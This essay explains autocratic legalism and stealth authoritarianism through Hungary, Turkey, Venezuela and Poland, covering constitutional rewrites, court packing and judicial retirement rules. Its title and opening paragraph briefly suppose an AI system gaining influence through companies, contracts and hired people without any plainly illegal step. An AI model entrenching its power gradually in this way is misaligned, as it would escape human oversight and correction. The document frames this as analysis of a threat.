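# Autocratic legalism and stealth authoritarianism: taking power through lawful forms, and what an AI system's version would be

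## What autocratic legalism and stealth authoritarianism mean

Autocratic legalism is the use of an electoral mandate and the law to remove limits on a leader's power. The leader wins a real election, then changes the constitution, the courts, the election rules and ordinary statutes through votes and decrees that the existing rules mostly allow, until voters can hardly remove him. Stealth authoritarianism, a closely related term, means entrenching power with legal tools that healthy democracies also use. Both terms date from the 2010s, and the cases scholars discuss most include Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Venezuela. In these countries, elections continued and parliaments kept sitting, and opponents had trouble identifying the moment when the government broke the rules. An AI system that gained influence through companies, contracts and hired people might likewise never take a plainly illegal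 step.

The constitutional courts of Turkey and Hungary show how the method works. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government in Turkey won a referendum on constitutional amendments that added judges to the Constitutional Court and widened the range of cases it could hear. A year later Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary made the same two changes, enlarging the court and letting individuals petition it directly if they believed the state had violated their rights. An opponent could call this court packing, which means adding judges to change how a court decides. The government could reply that a court facing a flood of petitions needs more judges, and that giving ordinary citizens access strengthens rights. Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of constitutional law who has followed Hungary closely, observed that critics could not tell whether the two governments were compromising their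 courts or strengthening them. The answer depended on who would choose the new judges, and in both countries the government's side would choose them.

### Legalism, constitutionalism and the rule of law

A lawyer who asks only whether the court reforms followed the prescribed procedure will find little wrong with them. This approach is legalism, which treats a law as valid if the right body made it in the right way, whatever its content. Constitutionalism, as Scheppele describes it, also requires protecting the liberty and dignity of individuals and keeping every holder of public power under binding legal checks, so that, among other things, the losers of one election can win the next.

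The rule of law means that law binds the rulers as well as the ruled. In *Stealth Authoritarianism*, the law professor Ozan Varol (2015) contrasts it with "rule by law", in which a government uses law to control the population and its own officials without accepting law as a limit on itself. Governments that rule by law are often open about their purpose. Varol's examples include the first Soviet constitution, which committed the state to stripping people of privileges that they might use against the socialist revolution. In the newer practice, by contrast, the laws look like those of a democracy.

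Legalism and constitutionalism usually lead to the same conclusion about a law, because a constitutional court strikes down properly enacted laws that violate the constitution's principles. They diverge when one party can amend the constitution alone. In 2010, Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68 percent of the seats with 53 percent of the vote, and Hungary's constitution allowed amendment by a single two-thirds vote of a one-chamber parliament. If a measure is challenged as unconstitutional, a government in that position can change the constitution to permit it, and a legalist would accept each change because it was properly enacted.

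Leaders who work this way appeal to democracy, arguing that unelected judges have no business obstructing leaders the people elected. Scheppele replies that a majority today has no right to take the choice away from a majority tomorrow. A court may therefore block an elected government for a time if doing so protects the competing parties, varied press, neutral election officials and independent judges that allow voters to dismiss that government later. This reply answers a leader who abolishes elections, but it is weaker against any one institutional change because, as Scheppele concedes, it is very hard to list the institutions that every constitutional democracy must have. For example, Britain and the United States both count as constitutional democracies, although American courts can annul an Act of Congress and British courts cannot annul an Act of Parliament.

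### Three accounts of the method

The phrase "autocratic legalism" comes from *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela* (2015), by the political scientist Javier Corrales. He described how Hugo Chávez and his successor Nicolás Maduro made law serve the presidency in three ways, which he called use, abuse and non-use.

Use means passing laws that strengthen the executive. Venezuela's 1999 constitution eliminated the Senate, and the legislature voted four times to let Chávez rule by decree. Corrales noticed that such laws often also included benefits for citizens or political groups, who then supported the whole law, at least at first. Abuse means one-sided enforcement. For example, the government denied critical newspapers the foreign currency they needed to buy paper, but was ready to grant it if they changed their editorial line. Non-use means not enforcing laws that would restrain the government,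 as when the authorities let the ruling party exceed its limits on campaign spending and airtime. Corrales describes non-use as a reliance on illegality, so his concept never implied that everything the Venezuelan government did was lawful.

Varol drew the boundary differently, defining stealth authoritarianism as using legal mechanisms found in regimes with good democratic credentials to serve anti-democratic ends. By "anti-democratic ends" he meant eroding partisan alternation, the passing of power between parties as voters change their minds. Most of his mechanisms operate below the level of the constitution. An official sues a journalist for libel where an older kind of ruler would have jailed him, or a prosecutor charges an opponent with tax evasion on good evidence while leaving other evaders alone. Governments can defend such laws by pointing to democracies that share them. If critics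 object to Russia's criminal defamation laws, for example, its government can point out that Canada and Italy have them too. Varol insisted that he was describing practices, not a type of regime, and he found instances in the United States.

Scheppele adopted Corrales's phrase but shifted the emphasis to the deliberate making of new law. In her account, autocratic legalism occurs when a leader combines an electoral mandate with constitutional and legal change to pursue an illiberal agenda. The first sign is a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check him, even when he makes it in the name of the voters. She classifies leaders by their ambition and their tools, so one who tries and fails still belongs in the category.

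These differences affect which cases count. Scheppele's main example is the replacement of a constitution, as in Venezuela and Hungary. Varol classed court packing and rewriting constitutions to remove checks as openly authoritarian rather than stealthy, because observers detect them fairly easily. Yet he discussed Hungary's constitutional changes as an example of stealth practices taking hold inside the European Union, and he admitted that the line is not always clear. The Turkish and Hungarian court reforms suggest why the line is hard to maintain, since everyone could see the new seats but people disagreed about their purpose.

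Scheppele's definition poses a different difficulty because it depends on reading a leader's purpose. A government that wants to repair a damaged constitution may need the same tools as one that wants to damage it. Dixon and Landau (2022) point out in *Healing Liberal Democracies* that the same mechanisms erode and restore constitutional democracies.

Later research has added to the list of known tools. *Autocratic Legalism 2.0* (de Sa e Silva, 2023) summarises a project on Brazil, India and South Africa, which found leaders using decrees, executive orders and gaps in existing law. Some did so because they lacked the legislative votes for anything larger, and others because the laws they inherited already served their purposes.

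### Neighbouring terms, and the difference from a coup

Several other terms largely overlap with these. David Landau's *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013) describes leaders who amend or replace a constitution to make the state significantly less democratic. This idea is narrower than Scheppele's because it leaves out ordinary legislation. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) uses "executive aggrandizement" for the process by which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one. In Bermeo's definition, each change is either put to some kind of vote or legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the product of a democratic mandate.

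Huq and Ginsburg (2018), in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, proposed a stricter test, "constitutional retrogression", which they defined as a slow but eventually substantial decay of competitive elections, the rights to speech and association, and the rule of law. All three must decline together. They applied the definition to the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, when President Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom of serving only two terms and tried to pack the Supreme Court. They called the court plan a low point for the rule of law but concluded that the New Deal did not qualify, because the government neither blocked party competition nor noticeably restricted speech. The test is useful because it can rule cases out, but a clear verdict may come late, after all three have declined.

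Mark Tushnet's older term, constitutional hardball, describes milder tactics that stay within the letter of constitutional law but strain the unwritten understandings rival parties rely on. Parties that alternate in office can play hardball for decades. In Scheppele's account, it becomes autocratic legalism when a player starts to dismantle the entrenched checks on power.

Executive aggrandizement differs from a coup, which Bermeo defines as an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state elites to oust the sitting executive. The aggrandizer is the sitting executive and stays in office. A closer comparison is the executive coup, or self-coup, in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution to gather power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counted five of these in the 1990s and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Everyone knows when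 a self-coup has suspended the constitution, but an aggrandizer keeps a constitution in force throughout, though perhaps a different one by the end, and moves too gradually for opponents to point to a single date.

### Why leaders chose legal means

Open repression is usually quicker than repression through law. Jailing a journalist silences him sooner than suing him for libel, and closing a civic group takes less effort than repeatedly inspecting it. Varol argues that rulers turned to the slower route because open repression became riskier after the Cold War. By 1998 the United States ran democracy programmes in more than 100 countries. Treaties gained clauses that allowed sanctions against governments that came to power by unconstitutional means, and international lenders attached legal reforms to their loans. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classed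 46 percent of countries as "not free" in 1972 and 24 percent in 2012. Openly authoritarian rulers also faced danger at home, as in Tunisia and Egypt, where crowds brought them down in 2011.

Outside monitors used checklists to assess whether a country had elections, courts and a constitution. A government could meet these criteria while changing how those institutions worked. Varol cites Polity, a widely used dataset that scores countries from −10 to +10. When he wrote, it gave Hungary 10 and Turkey 9. In his view, the monitors had in effect taught rulers which practices to avoid.

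Varol models leaders' incentives, and he grants that this gives a reductive picture of politicians. The model shows why a calculating leader would prefer law, which is not quite evidence that Orbán or Erdoğan made the calculation. Still, two findings fit it. Bermeo found that even coup leaders had begun to profess respect for legality. Before 1990, 35 percent of successful coups came with a promise to hold elections and restore democracy, and afterwards 85 percent did. Corrales attributes Venezuela's slide into harsher rule partly to the ruling party's weakening at the polls and partly to a foreign policy that by 2010 shielded it from outside pressure. In early 2014 the government forcibly broke up 34 percent of protests, against 7 percent in the worst year under Chávez. Repression grew once the government had less to fear from abroad, though it also faced a much larger wave of protest that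 year, which was a greater threat to it.

According to Scheppele, people know the stories of Hitler and Stalin, at least in outline, and have learned from them to fear declared emergencies, paramilitaries, mass arrests, total ideologies and tanks in the streets. A leader who avoids all of these looks normal. He leaves a few opposition newspapers and weak parties in place, and he puts pressure on his opponents through their jobs and businesses, where courts seldom recognise a violated right. The most important changes are to things like judicial appointments and parliamentary procedure, which few citizens follow.

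Bermeo adds a point about legitimacy that Varol's costs do not fully capture. These leaders followed proper procedure because the public valued it, and they wanted the authority that a duly passed law confers. In Turkey, the changes also appealed because many of them reduced the power of military and civilian elites with poor democratic records. Bermeo reports that even critics saw the changes as partly democratising.

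### Who governed when

The four governments moved at different speeds. Chávez and Orbán replaced their countries' constitutions soon after taking office, while Erdoğan governed for years before it was clear he meant to restructure the state. In Poland, the Law and Justice party, led by Jarosław Kaczyński, began with the Constitutional Tribunal.

| Country | The governments in question | What followed, to late 2026 |
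| --- | --- | --- |
| Venezuela | Hugo Chávez, president from 1999 until his death in 2013, then Nicolás Maduro | US forces seized Maduro in January 2026; his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president |
| Turkey | Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party, in government since the election of 2002 | Erdoğan, prime minister from 2003, has been president since 2014 |
| Hungary | Viktor Orbán and Fidesz, from 2010 (Orbán had also led a coalition from 1998 to 2002) | Fidesz lost the election of April 2026 to the Tisza party, whose leader, Péter Magyar, became prime minister |
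| Poland | Law and Justice, from 2015 to 2023 | Donald Tusk has led a coalition government since December 2023, alongside presidents whom Law and Justice had backed: Andrzej Duda until August 2025, then Karol Nawrocki |

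## Rewriting the constitution

A constitution restrains a government mainly because the government cannot change it alone. Many constitutions require a two-thirds vote in parliament to pass an amendment. One party seldom wins that many seats, so the governing party usually needs votes from other parties. This protection disappears when one party wins two-thirds of the seats.

In Hungary, Fidesz won a large enough majority in 2010 to change the constitution on its own. In Venezuela, Chávez had voters elect an assembly to write a new constitution, and in Turkey, Erdoğan put his amendments to referendums. Poland's government never had the votes to change the constitution, which made its conduct easier to challenge.

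### Hungary's two-thirds majority

In Hungary's April 2010 election, Fidesz and its small ally, the Christian Democrats, won 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, five more than they needed for a two-thirds majority. In testimony to the US Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, Scheppele (2013) traced what followed to the combination of two older rules. The 1990 election law gave the winning party extra seats to help it form a stable government, and the communist constitution of 1949 allowed amendments by a two-thirds vote.

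In the mid-1990s, when an earlier government held two-thirds of the seats, parliament tried to make the constitution harder to replace by requiring four-fifths of its members to agree before anyone could start preparing a new one. Fidesz deleted this requirement a month into its term. It could do so with its two-thirds majority because repealing the rule did not itself require four-fifths.

Fidesz amended the old constitution twelve times in its first year. The *Opinion on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013), by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recounts that some of these amendments responded to Constitutional Court rulings. In 2010, parliament wanted to tax bonuses that former senior officials had already received, and it amended the constitution to permit this where a bonus offended "good morals". The court struck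 down the tax because a bonus paid under the law in force could not offend good morals. Parliament then amended the same article to allow retroactive taxation outright and passed the tax again. In May 2011 the court struck it down a second time, because it violated human dignity. The power to amend did not free the government from the court, because judges who were still independent could find another principle in the text.

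The government changed procedural rules to get a law on the recognition of churches through parliament. In December 2011 the court annulled the law because parliament had accepted last-minute amendments that its own house rules forbade. Parliament could have passed the law again under those rules, but it changed them to allow last-minute amendments and then passed the law, which made the second version hard to fault on legal grounds.

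By then parliament had adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law. Fidesz had not told voters during the 2010 campaign that it would replace the whole system. Parliament debated the secretly drafted text for a month, and in April 2011 only the Fidesz bloc voted for it. The constitution took effect on 1 January 2012 without a referendum. According to Scheppele, members of the bloc introduced many of this period's changes as private members' bills, which avoided the public consultation that government bills required. A new rule also let parliament end debate on any subject by a two-thirds vote. Some constitutional amendments went from proposal to enactment in a few weeks.

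*The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (2018) points out that parliament enacted the Fundamental Law under the old constitution's own rules, apart from a special provision in the house rules. On that view, the content was revolutionary but the procedure was not. Imre Vörös, who sat on the Constitutional Court in the 1990s, called the constitutional changes "an unconstitutional coup d'état", a phrase that appears in EUROPEUM's *The sovereign protection office as the tip of the iceberg*. The two judgements are compatible if the first concerns the individual steps and the second their total effect.

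### The Fourth Amendment

The contest with the court continued after parliament replaced the constitution. Alongside the Fundamental Law, parliament had passed a set of Transitional Provisions, which it wanted to have the same standing as the constitution. In December 2012 the court annulled part of them on formal grounds, since many were not transitional. According to the Hungarian government's *Background Document on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law*, this ruling made a further amendment necessary. Parliament adopted it on 11 March 2013, adding 15 pages to a 45-page constitution.

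The Venice Commission did not accept that the ruling had required this. The judges had left parliament to decide which of the annulled provisions it still needed and at what level of law to enact them. The amendment also went well beyond those provisions, adding constitutional rules on churches, political advertising, student grants and homelessness, all subjects on which the court had recently ruled. On 20 December 2012, for example, the court had struck down a statutory definition of the family as too narrow because the state should also protect other households, such as unmarried couples in lasting partnerships. Less than three months later, the amendment made marriage and the parent-child relationship the constitutional basis of family ties. The government maintained that ordinary laws could still protect other families.

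Two further provisions concerned the court itself. One repealed all its rulings from before 2012 but preserved their legal effects. The other limited its review of constitutional amendments to whether parliament had followed the correct procedure. The government presented this as expanding the court's powers, since the court had earlier declined to review amendments at all. But the judges had suggested in the December ruling that they might examine an amendment's content, and the new text ruled this out. Hungary's human rights commissioner then asked the court to annul many of the new provisions. The judges found no basis for doing so and would not extend their powers without explicit authorisation. However, the Hungarian Constitutional Court's *Decision 12/2013 on constitutionality of the Fourth Amendment of the Fundamental Law* (2013) committed them to continue reading the Fundamental Law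 as a coherent whole.

The government had a reasonable defence. A two-thirds majority of parliament has the power to make Hungary's constitution, and amending it is one way for elected politicians to answer judges. Austria's parliament had also overridden its constitutional court by amendment, and courts in most European countries do not review the content of amendments. The Venice Commission accepted much of this, but it objected that Hungary's government was overriding the court systematically with the votes of one bloc. It considered such amendments justified only in particular cases, after thorough preparation and public debate and with broad political agreement. After seeing a draft of the Commission's opinion, the government promised to withdraw some measures, including a special tax to cover the cost of court judgments, but it kept the limit on reviewing amendments.

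The two-thirds rule also constrained later governments. Fidesz used its majority to pass numerous "cardinal laws", which only another two-thirds vote can change, on matters including taxation, family policy and education. *Disabling the constitution* (2012) described the combined result as giving Fidesz maximum room for manoeuvre while lastingly protecting its power, policies and people. The government answered that Hungary had no more cardinal laws than before. The Venice Commission did not dispute the count, but pointed out that parliament had given this status to whole statutes, including detailed regulations, when it could have reserved it for basic principles. Voters gain little by electing a new majority if it cannot change such rules.

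### New constitutions and referendums in Venezuela and Turkey

Chávez started from a weaker position than Orbán. He won the presidency in 1998 as an outsider, and his new party had little control over the other branches of government. He therefore called a constituent assembly, a body that voters elect to write a new constitution, and designed the rules for electing it. His side won 95 percent of the seats with about 60 percent of the vote. Its share of seats exceeded its share of votes by about 35 percentage points, compared with 15 for Fidesz.

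Venezuela's 1999 constitution abolished the Senate, which had been able to block the president. It also banned public funding for political organisations, as Corrales notes, and let the president dissolve the legislature under certain conditions. The president could now propose amendments or a complete rewrite, so the person most likely to benefit from the next change could initiate it. A later amendment loosened the limits on presidential terms.

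Erdoğan changed Turkey's constitution through a series of referendums. The 2010 amendments reshaped the Constitutional Court. The April 2017 amendments abolished the post of prime minister and gave all executive power to the president, including a wide power to issue decrees with the force of law. They also reduced parliament's ability to act against the president's wishes, strengthened his influence over the appointment of judges, and made it possible for Erdoğan to stay in office until 2029, and perhaps until 2034.

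Voters approved the package by 51 percent to 49, giving it the popular consent that Hungary's Fundamental Law never had. But a two-point margin is thin support for rules that will bind every later government, the vote took place under a state of emergency, and voters could only accept or reject the package as a whole.

### How rights clauses divide opponents

Leaders who need voters' approval have a reason to offer them something. Corrales lists Venezuelan laws that mixed benefits for citizens with new executive powers, starting with the 1999 constitution, which contained many democratic innovations. Landau writes that clauses for recalling a president and for including civic groups in the selection of judges can widen participation, and he reports that some scholars credit Venezuela and Ecuador with real progress in widening it. Ecuador's 2008 constitution, written by an assembly that President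 Rafael Correa had convened, combined a very powerful presidency with a longer list of rights. It won 64 percent of the vote in a referendum.

A constitution that combines new rights with a stronger presidency divides opponents because they have to accept or reject all of it. People who have campaigned for years for the right to recall a president may tolerate a stronger presidency to get it. Others, who worry mainly about the presidency, vote no and then appear to be against the rights. Citizens gain the new right as soon as the constitution takes effect, but the added presidential powers do harm only when a president uses them, perhaps years later and perhaps against the courts that citizens would need to enforce the right.

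The same bundling occurs in ordinary legislation. In 2010 Venezuela passed laws on communal councils, local bodies that received public money and legal powers to provide services and carry out public works. The laws gave residents a possible role in running their neighbourhoods. But the communal councils had to work with the state, and they often took over the roles of elected mayors and municipal councils. None of the laws required the communal councils to hold competitive elections for their representatives.

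Voters in a referendum give a single answer to the whole package, so it is hard to say how many votes the rights clauses win. Such clauses are sometimes sincere, as Turkey's partly democratising changes suggest. Separate votes on each clause would let people accept the rights and reject the new powers, but the leader's side usually decides what goes on the ballot. Fidesz had less need to use rights clauses to win support at home because it could change the constitution without anyone else's votes.

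### Poland and the limits of amendment thresholds

Law and Justice governed Poland from 2015 without enough seats to amend the constitution. It could pass ordinary statutes, but a statute that contradicts the constitution is unlawful however large the majority behind it. Critics could therefore point to the article they thought a new law broke. Orbán's opponents in Hungary had no fixed text to appeal to, because his government could amend the constitution.

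Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, the government's first target, could strike down statutes, and the president could veto them. In the summer of 2017, after street protests, President Duda refused to sign two of three bills on the judiciary, although the governing party, Law and Justice, had backed his candidacy. The threshold for amending the constitution did not stop the government from starting to take over the courts, but it left the government open to charges of illegality. In Hungary, Orbán could answer such charges with a new amendment.

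Landau doubts that making constitutions harder to amend would be enough protection. He finds that thresholds outside the United States are often fairly low, and that governing parties reach even the demanding ones surprisingly often. Leaders who cannot amend a constitution can usually replace it, as Chávez did, and a stricter amendment rule may make replacement more attractive. Some leaders also try to lower the threshold. Landau's example is Shinzo Abe, who as prime minister of Japan announced that he wanted to reduce the parliamentary majority required for constitutional change from two-thirds to a simple majority. Landau saw little risk that this would make Japan wholly undemocratic, but it would have let one dominant party entrench whatever changes it liked.

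A more selective design would make most provisions easy to amend and protect those an aggrandizer is likely to attack. Landau finds that where constitutions already have such tiers, the strictest tends to cover principles such as human dignity, which these leaders have little reason to touch. To do better, drafters would have to guess which structural rules a future government will attack, because protecting all of them might make the constitution too rigid to govern under. They can at least avoid the mistake in Hungary's four-fifths rule by requiring the same special majority to repeal a rule as to do what it restricts.

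## Taking control of the courts

A constitution that the government cannot amend restrains it only if judges enforce it. Friendly judges are useful even to a government that can amend the constitution at will, as Fidesz's conflict with Hungary's Constitutional Court showed. Leaders who wanted to remove checks on their power therefore turned to the courts early. They changed rules that every country must have in some form, such as how many judges sit on a court, when they retire, who chooses them and who can discipline them.

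### Adding seats

Court packing is quick because the government does not have to remove anyone. After its 2010 victory, Fidesz enlarged Hungary's Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15. It also changed the committee that nominated judges. Each party in parliament had previously had one member, so the governing party needed support from others for its candidates. Fidesz allotted the places by share of parliamentary seats, and could then nominate and elect judges alone. It still needed three years to capture the court, because the sitting judges served out their terms and continued to rule against the government.

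Turkey's 2010 amendments enlarged both the Constitutional Court and the council that oversees the appointment, promotion and discipline of ordinary judges. The change to the council affected more of the judiciary, because the council's members influence the careers of judges throughout the country.

In 2004, Chávez's supporters in Venezuela's legislature enlarged the country's highest court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats. Corrales dates the ruling party's total control of the court from 2005. He cites a study of the 45,474 rulings the court had issued since then, which found none against the government. The size of that total is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of a supreme court's cases are routine and people with good cases against the government may have stopped bringing them. Still, an independent court would very likely have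 ruled against the government at least once in that time.

### Lowering the retirement age

Hungary's government removed many of the people who ran the ordinary courts by lowering judges' mandatory retirement age from 70 to 62, starting in 2012. The most senior judges led the courts, so the early retirements opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. The head of a new National Judicial Office, whom parliament had elected by a two-thirds vote for a nine-year term, had a large say in who replaced the retired judges. The government said it wanted to align judges' retirement with the general pension age and bring younger people into the profession.

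The European Commission challenged the law as age discrimination, and in November 2012 the EU Court of Justice ruled against Hungary. The EU court accepted that the government's aims were legitimate, but objected that the law took eight years off judges' careers without a gradual transition, even though the general pension age was about to rise. Hungary's Constitutional Court had already annulled the rule in July. But by then the government had retired many of the judges and could appoint new court presidents. In 2013 parliament offered the retired judges reinstatement or compensation, but former court presidents could return to their old posts only if these were still vacant.

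The type of legal claim also limited what the judges could win. Because the Commission had argued the case as discrimination at work, the EU court examined how the law treated older employees, not whether the government was taking over the judiciary. People who win a discrimination case usually get their job back or money, and neither remedy removed the new court presidents.

A court can prevent this outcome by acting before its final judgment. In 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age of its Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. That October the EU court ordered Poland to suspend the change while the case continued, and the judges, including the Supreme Court's president, went back to work.

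### Two sets of judges for Poland's Constitutional Tribunal

The Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, elects the 15 judges of the Constitutional Tribunal for single nine-year terms. The dispute over the Tribunal's membership began before Law and Justice took office. In June 2015 the governing coalition, led by the liberal-centrist Civic Platform, changed the law so that the outgoing Sejm could fill five seats that would fall vacant around the time of the October election, which Civic Platform expected to lose. European Pravda's *Спільна справа влади та опозиції* (2026), a history of the dispute, quotes Civic Platform MP Robert Kropiwnicki arguing that the Tribunal might otherwise be unable to sit with all its judges for months.

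The Sejm elected the five judges on 8 October, but President Duda refused to take their oaths. After Law and Justice won the election, it had the new Sejm cancel all five appointments and, on 2 December, elect five other judges. Duda began swearing them in that night. The next day, as Antena 3's *Criza politică din Polonia, explicată în 5 pași* recounts, the Tribunal ruled that three of the October elections were valid and two were not. The old Sejm could fill the three seats whose terms had ended while it was in office, but the other two terms ended later, so the new Sejm had the right to fill those seats.

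The Tribunal also ruled that Duda had to swear in the lawfully elected judges immediately. He did not, and three judges chosen by Law and Justice occupied seats that lawfully belonged to others. Poles came to call these three *dublerzy*, or understudies.

Law and Justice has consistently maintained that it acted lawfully. *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (Szczerbiak, 2026) summarizes the party's position that it was correcting a defeated majority's improper attempt to keep its influence, and that the Tribunal had no jurisdiction to rule on the three disputed appointments. Kaczyński defended the speed of the operation by saying that serious errors need quick correction. The party had good grounds for complaint about two seats, as the Tribunal itself confirmed, and it could have filled only those two. Its claim to the other three depends on the jurisdiction argument,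 which would leave the Sejm and the president to decide whether their own appointments were legal.

Law and Justice needed more than the three disputed judges for a majority on the 15-member Tribunal. It gained that majority as other judges' terms ended and the Sejm filled the vacancies, as it was entitled to do. But the three disputed appointments left the Tribunal's status open to challenge. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that a case heard by one of the three had not come before a lawfully established court.

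### Withholding rulings and choosing a court's president

Until it had a majority on the Tribunal, Poland's government needed a way to deal with rulings against it. Hindustan Times' *Poland's president won't swear in judges and its government won't publish rulings* explains that a Tribunal ruling takes effect only once the government publishes it in the official journal. Publication is normally a clerical duty, but a government can block a ruling by refusing to publish it.

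The new parliament passed laws that changed how the Tribunal handled cases, how many judges had to take part and what majority they needed. In March 2016 the Tribunal struck down the first of these changes. Prime Minister Beata Szydło's government refused to publish the ruling, saying the judges had not followed the correct procedure, by which it meant the one they had just found unconstitutional. If a court must use a disputed procedure to decide whether that procedure is valid, parliament can make any restriction on the court very hard to challenge. Parliament kept passing laws about the Tribunal, which kept rejecting them, until the end of 2016.

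The standoff ended when the Tribunal got a new president, Julia Przyłębska, one of the judges Law and Justice had chosen. Under the Polish constitution, the judges put forward candidates and the president of Poland appoints one of them. According to *Rule of law* (2025), a press release from the EU Court of Justice (CJEU), the meeting to choose the candidates in December 2016 was held the day it was called, although one judge was away. Of the 14 judges present, eight refused to vote and asked for a postponement so the absent judge could attend. The other six went ahead, and Duda appointed Przyłębska although a majority of the judges had not supported the candidates. Under her presidency, the three disputed judges began hearing cases.

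Replacing a court's president matters because the president controls much of the court's daily work, and one appointment is easier to arrange than a new majority. Poland's government took the same approach to lower courts in 2017. Duda signed only one of that summer's three judiciary bills, and it gave the justice minister six months to dismiss lower-court presidents without special grounds. Hungary's government had achieved much the same result through retirement, which didn't require a separate decision to dismiss each president.

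### Changing who appoints and disciplines judges

A government that controls appointments can change a whole judiciary without intervening repeatedly. In Poland, the National Council of the Judiciary proposes candidates for judgeships. Judges chose most of its members from among themselves until a law of December 2017 gave that choice to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. New judges then depended for their appointment on a council that the parliamentary majority had largely selected. Sitting judges kept their posts but needed the same council's support for promotion.

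Governments could still punish judges they could not replace. Poland gave its Supreme Court a new Disciplinary Chamber with power over cases against judges. The EU court doubted the chamber's independence and in April 2020 ordered Poland to stop using it for those cases until a final judgment. Venezuela had less need of such a chamber because, as Corrales notes, many lower-level judges there had no secure tenure, and the authorities often penalised them for ruling the wrong way. Both kinds of discipline also affect judges who are not punished, since they can see which rulings put a career at risk.

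Poland's government said it was reorganising the courts and fixing problems in how they worked, according to iefimerida's *Τι πυροδότησε την πολιτική κρίση στην Πολωνία*. It also said it had borrowed all of its judicial reforms from other EU countries. The comparison has some force, because politicians in several established democracies choose judges or members of judicial councils. But those countries did not necessarily combine this, as Poland did, with a power to dismiss court presidents and a new chamber to discipline judges, or make all three changes while withholding a constitutional court's rulings.

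### What a captured court does for the government

A government that captures a constitutional court removes a check on its actions, and can also use the court to obtain results that would be awkward to seek elsewhere. European Pravda's *Як політична боротьба у Польщі паралізувала Конституційний суд* (2026) reports that Law and Justice's majority used Poland's Constitutional Tribunal to push through unpopular changes that it was afraid to put to a vote in the Sejm. Politicians could then present a political choice as a legal requirement, and no member of parliament had to vote for it.

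The Tribunal, whose own membership was in dispute, also protected the rest of the takeover, including other disputed appointments, from outside scrutiny. In July 2021 it refused to recognise the EU court's interim orders on the organisation and jurisdiction of Polish courts. That October it rejected national courts' power under EU law to review how judges were appointed, including the judicial council's role in selecting them.

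The European Commission brought both rulings before the EU court, which decided the case on 18 December 2025. It held that the Tribunal had breached the right to effective judicial protection and had denied both the primacy of EU law and the binding effect of the EU court's decisions. It also found that Poland had broken fundamental rules of its own procedures when it appointed the three judges in 2015 and the president in 2016. The court concluded that the Tribunal therefore did not meet EU law's requirement of an independent and impartial tribunal established by law.

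Law and Justice's supporters see this as an outside court taking power that Poland never gave it. One of the party's former prime ministers called the judgment a "usurpation" that would deprive Poland of its sovereignty, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). The sovereignty argument has respectable precedents, such as the German Constitutional Court's 2020 ruling that the EU court had exceeded its powers in a case about bond purchases. The EU court answers that only EU courts can decide where EU powers end, which will not persuade anyone who thinks national constitutions set the limit. The finding about appointments is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it rests on breaches of Polish rules that the Polish Tribunal itself identified in December 2015.

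The EU court's judgment came ten years after the disputed appointments and two years after Law and Justice lost power. Poland has to comply, and the Commission can ask for financial penalties if Poland does not, but the court cannot appoint or remove Polish judges. In 2026 Tusk's government and President Nawrocki were still fighting over who could fill the seats.

### Venezuela's tribunal and the 2024 election

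Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal intervened more directly in who ruled the country. It dismissed the opposition's complaint of fraud in the 2013 presidential election, which Maduro had won by 1.5 percentage points. In 2017 it ruled against the powers of the opposition-controlled legislature.

Landau and Dixon call this use of courts "abusive judicial review". Hernández (2024), in *Abusive Constitutionalism and Autocratic Legalism*, applies the idea to Venezuela. He considers a ruling abusive if the court is not independent of the government and the ruling violates human rights or the core of constitutional democracy. Both conditions are needed because any court that annuls a popular law can be accused of acting politically. The evidence that the court is dependent must also come from outside the ruling itself, or critics could call any decision they disliked abusive. In Venezuela, such evidence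 includes the packing of the court in 2004 and its record since then.

The tribunal's rulings before the 2024 election show how narrow legal points could be used to remove a rival. In October 2023 opposition parties and civic groups held a primary to choose a joint presidential candidate. More than two million people took part, and María Corina Machado won. On 30 October the tribunal's Electoral Chamber suspended the primary, ruling that only the state's electoral authority could organise elections. The organisers had regarded the primary as a civil-society consultation that did not need the state's permission.

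In January 2024 another chamber upheld a ban on Machado holding office, imposed by the comptroller general, the official who audits public money. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had held in 2011 that only a criminal court could take away a person's right to stand for election. But the tribunal's Constitutional Chamber had declared that position inapplicable in Venezuela, so the judges upholding the ban could rely on a Venezuelan precedent. By August 2024 the tribunal had not published the full text of either the primary ruling or the Machado ruling, so lawyers could not properly examine the reasons for them.

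On 29 July, a few hours after the polls closed, the head of the electoral authority announced that Maduro had won, without releasing the voting records. Foreign governments asked Venezuela to publish them and allow an independent check. Maduro instead asked the Electoral Chamber to audit the election. Hernández points out that the chamber had jurisdiction over electoral disputes but no authority to check the vote count itself. The petition moved the argument away from the missing records and into a court that the government controlled. Maduro began another term in January 2025.

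### The vacant presidency

After US forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, the tribunal had to deal with a vacant presidency. Under Venezuela's constitution, if a president is temporarily unable to govern for any reason, the vice-president takes over for 90 days, and the National Assembly can extend this by another 90. After that, the Assembly can declare the absence permanent. The vice-president then governs only until a new election, which the authorities must call within 30 days.

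Within hours of the operation, the Constitutional Chamber ordered Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez to assume the president's powers, though no one had brought a case. Hernández (2026), in *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela after Maduro*, explains that the chamber avoided both kinds of vacancy by calling Maduro's situation a "forced absence", a category that does not appear in the constitution. This gave Rodríguez the president's powers without the time limits. The chamber cited the need for administrative continuity, as it had in January 2013, when it let Maduro, then vice-president, govern while Chávez was ill in Cuba instead of declaring a vacancy.

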